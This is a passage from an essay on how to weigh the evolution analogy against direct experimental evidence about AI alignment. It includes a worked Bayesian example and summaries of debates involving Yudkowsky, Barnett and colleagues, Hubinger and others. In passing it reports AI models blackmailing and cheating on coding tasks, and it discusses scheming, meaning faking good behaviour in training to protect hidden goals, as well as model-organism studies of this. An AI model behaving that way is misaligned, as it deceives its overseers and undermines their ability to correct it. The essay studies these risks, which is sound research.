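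### When direct evidence takes over

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* makes a different case against the analogy. Most wars have had fewer than a million casualties, which is a reasonable starting point for a guess about the next war. But estimating casualties in the war between Russia and Ukraine this way would be absurd, because almost any evidence from that war is better than an average over all wars.

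The essay argues that in 2005, a comparison with evolution might have been a reasonable part of a best guess about AI. Researchers can now measure how models trained by a particular method behave in unfamiliar conditions, and the essay argues that even poor measurements of this kind are much better evidence than the analogy. A commenter extends the point to individual learning, which they consider closer to language models than evolution is, but still less relevant than experiments on the models.

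*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes a similar argument against Yudkowsky and Soares. Millions of people use AIs every day in situations that never came up in training, and they rarely, if ever, catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a model's friendliness reveals little about its motives, because developers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu reply that we could be equally suspicious of anyone. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everybody, but the idea isn't plausible without specific evidence.

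Yudkowsky's *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology* (2024) presents a dialogue about a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays early investors with later investors' money. The scheme's spokesman tells people to ignore theories and look at the record, in which everyone who withdrew after two years got back 144 percent of their money. An honest fund that grew by 20 percent a year would have the same record. A thousand more satisfied investors wouldn't help distinguish the two, because a fraud that is still attracting money would pay them too. Any prediction about whether the next investors will be paid therefore depends on a theory of where the money comes from.

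The cookies and the Ponzi scheme lead to opposite conclusions mainly because we already know that poisoners are rare in offices and that a fund promising high returns every year is quite likely to be a fraud. We have no comparable track record for AIs more capable than people.

Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for behaviour that both sides would predict, such as politeness in chats. Some experiments are more informative. For example, after Anthropic trained a model to advise people on their dilemmas, the model behaved better when it faced dilemmas itself. A model that had only learned which phrases get approval in a chat should have improved much less from that training.

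Barnett and colleagues also complain that the theory makes no testable predictions about systems before superintelligence. A commenter on their essay replies that some dangers may appear only in very capable systems, so a logical argument for them can be valid without current examples. The commenter is right, but then bad behaviour in current models can't support the theory either. Yudkowsky and Soares do cite such behaviour, including blackmail and cheating on coding tasks, as something their theory predicts. Mowshowitz's test also applies here. If finding these behaviours makes the theory more likely, then looking hard and not finding them must make it less likely.

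### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how an analogy and direct evidence combine. Two people each start by giving a 50 percent chance to the claim that advanced AIs will have goals far from those their developers intended. They then consider the human case, in which people's goals differ from genetic fitness. If the evolution analogy is relevant, this outcome had a probability of 0.8 given that the claim is true and 0.2 given that it is false. If the analogy is irrelevant, the probability was 0.5 either way.

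The first person, a sceptic, thinks the analogy has a 30 percent chance of being relevant. For this person, the probability of the human outcome is

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.59 if the claim is true

0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.41 if it is false

The chance that the claim is true is now 0.59 / (0.59 + 0.41), or 59 percent. The other person gives the analogy a 90 percent chance of being relevant, so the same steps lead to 77 percent.

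Suppose they then see independent results from experiments on models, and these results are five times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. The sceptic's odds were 0.59 to 0.41, or 1.44 to 1. Dividing by five gives 0.29 to 1, which is a probability of 22 percent. The table repeats this calculation for evidence of different strengths, with the gaps calculated before rounding.

| Direct evidence against the claim | Sceptic | Believer | Gap |
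|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 77% | 18 points |
| 2 to 1 | 42% | 63% | 21 points |
| 5 to 1 | 22% | 40% | 18 points |
| 20 to 1 | 7% | 14% | 8 points |

Moderate evidence makes both people more optimistic without bringing them closer together. It divides their odds of a bad outcome by the same number, so the believer's odds stay about 2.3 times the sceptic's. The gap in percentage points is largest when their probabilities are on either side of 50 percent, and it becomes small only when the evidence is strong enough to push both towards zero. Even then, the believer thinks a bad outcome is twice as likely as the sceptic does, which could matter a great deal if the outcome is a catastrophe.

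Real evidence is rarely as independent as the example assumes. The finding that CoinRun agents ran past the coin made the claim more likely, but it also gave people a reason to think that training resembles evolution.

### How strong is today's evidence?

*Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (2023) argues that the optimists and pessimists are discussing different kinds of system. The pessimists' arguments concern AIs that model the world and plan as people do but are much more powerful. The optimists' evidence comes from language models, which the essay considers safer. It compares using language models to predict an AGI's behaviour with studying gorilla brains to learn how to win a philosophical debate with a person.

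This objection can greatly weaken the evidence. Suppose good behaviour in current models would count 20 to 1 against the claim if future systems resemble them, but there is only a 50 percent chance that they will. If they don't, the good behaviour was equally likely either way. The strength of the evidence is then

(0.5 × 20/21 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 1/21 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 2.7

or 2.7 to 1. The sceptic ends up at 35 percent and the believer at 56 percent, slightly further apart than before they saw any experiments. On these assumptions, even perfect evidence from current models could never count for more than 3 to 1.

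However, the essay's reason for doubting the resemblance has weakened. It argued that language models were safe for the same reason they were limited, and that they would never make outstanding scientific discoveries at any size. Models have since solved famous open problems in mathematics. Either the limit never existed, or developers removed it by adding large amounts of reinforcement learning. If they removed it, the essay's reasoning implies that current models may no longer be safe, but also that experiments on them are now relevant.

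One reviewer of the essay thought it went too far, because existing systems probably already capture some of the brain's most important algorithms. But the reviewer also pointed out that theories predicting catastrophe are consistent with roughly the amount of good behaviour seen so far. These theories predict danger when an AI has a complex goal, faces situations that developers can't simulate well, and is capable enough for its mistakes to be catastrophic, and the reviewer said that no AI then in use met all three conditions. If that is right, good behaviour up to that point is weak evidence against these theories, just as the early payments from the Ponzi scheme were weak evidence that it was sound.

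Hubinger takes a similar position in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, but he gives each danger its own probability. At the start of 2024, he gave a 5 to 10 percent chance that pretraining alone would create a catastrophically misaligned model. By November 2025 he had lowered this to between 1 and 5 percent, because much larger models had continued to behave like predictors of text. His greatest worry, at 20 to 25 percent in 2024, was reinforcement learning on long tasks that reward gaining resources and influence, such as running a company. It was still his greatest worry in 2025, because developers had done little training of that kind. A commenter on the essay disagrees that the hard problems remain untested, arguing that today's AIs have already shown that intelligence doesn't always look like ruthless optimization.

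*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* (2025) describes another change of mind. Scheming here means performing well in training in order to protect long-term goals. The Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek R1 knows a lot about AI training and can reason at length, but the essay reports no signs of scheming in its written reasoning during ordinary training. Mainly for this reason, the essay lowers the chance of scheming in the first AIs that could speed up alignment research tenfold from about 25 percent to about 15 percent. That is equivalent to evidence of

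(0.25 / 0.75) / (0.15 / 0.85) ≈ 1.9

or about 2 to 1, which is where the gap in the table is widest. The essay's estimate for vastly superhuman AIs barely changed. Direct evidence can also become outdated quickly. GLM-5.3 has since reasoned about its own training without prompting, though not with clearly bad aims.

Researchers can make their evidence more relevant by creating the feature they are worried about. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* describes "model organisms", real models in which researchers try to produce misalignment and then test remedies. Hubinger wants to do this with reinforcement learning on long tasks, to see whether a model trained to pursue distant goals starts faking good behaviour to protect them.

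Mowshowitz says that using experiments on current systems to learn about dangerous future ones "assumes the conclusion". His objection is weaker against an experiment of this kind, because the model would have the long-term goals that current models are thought to lack. But the model would still not be more intelligent than the people testing it, and Hubinger regards overseeing a more intelligent system as a separate hard problem.
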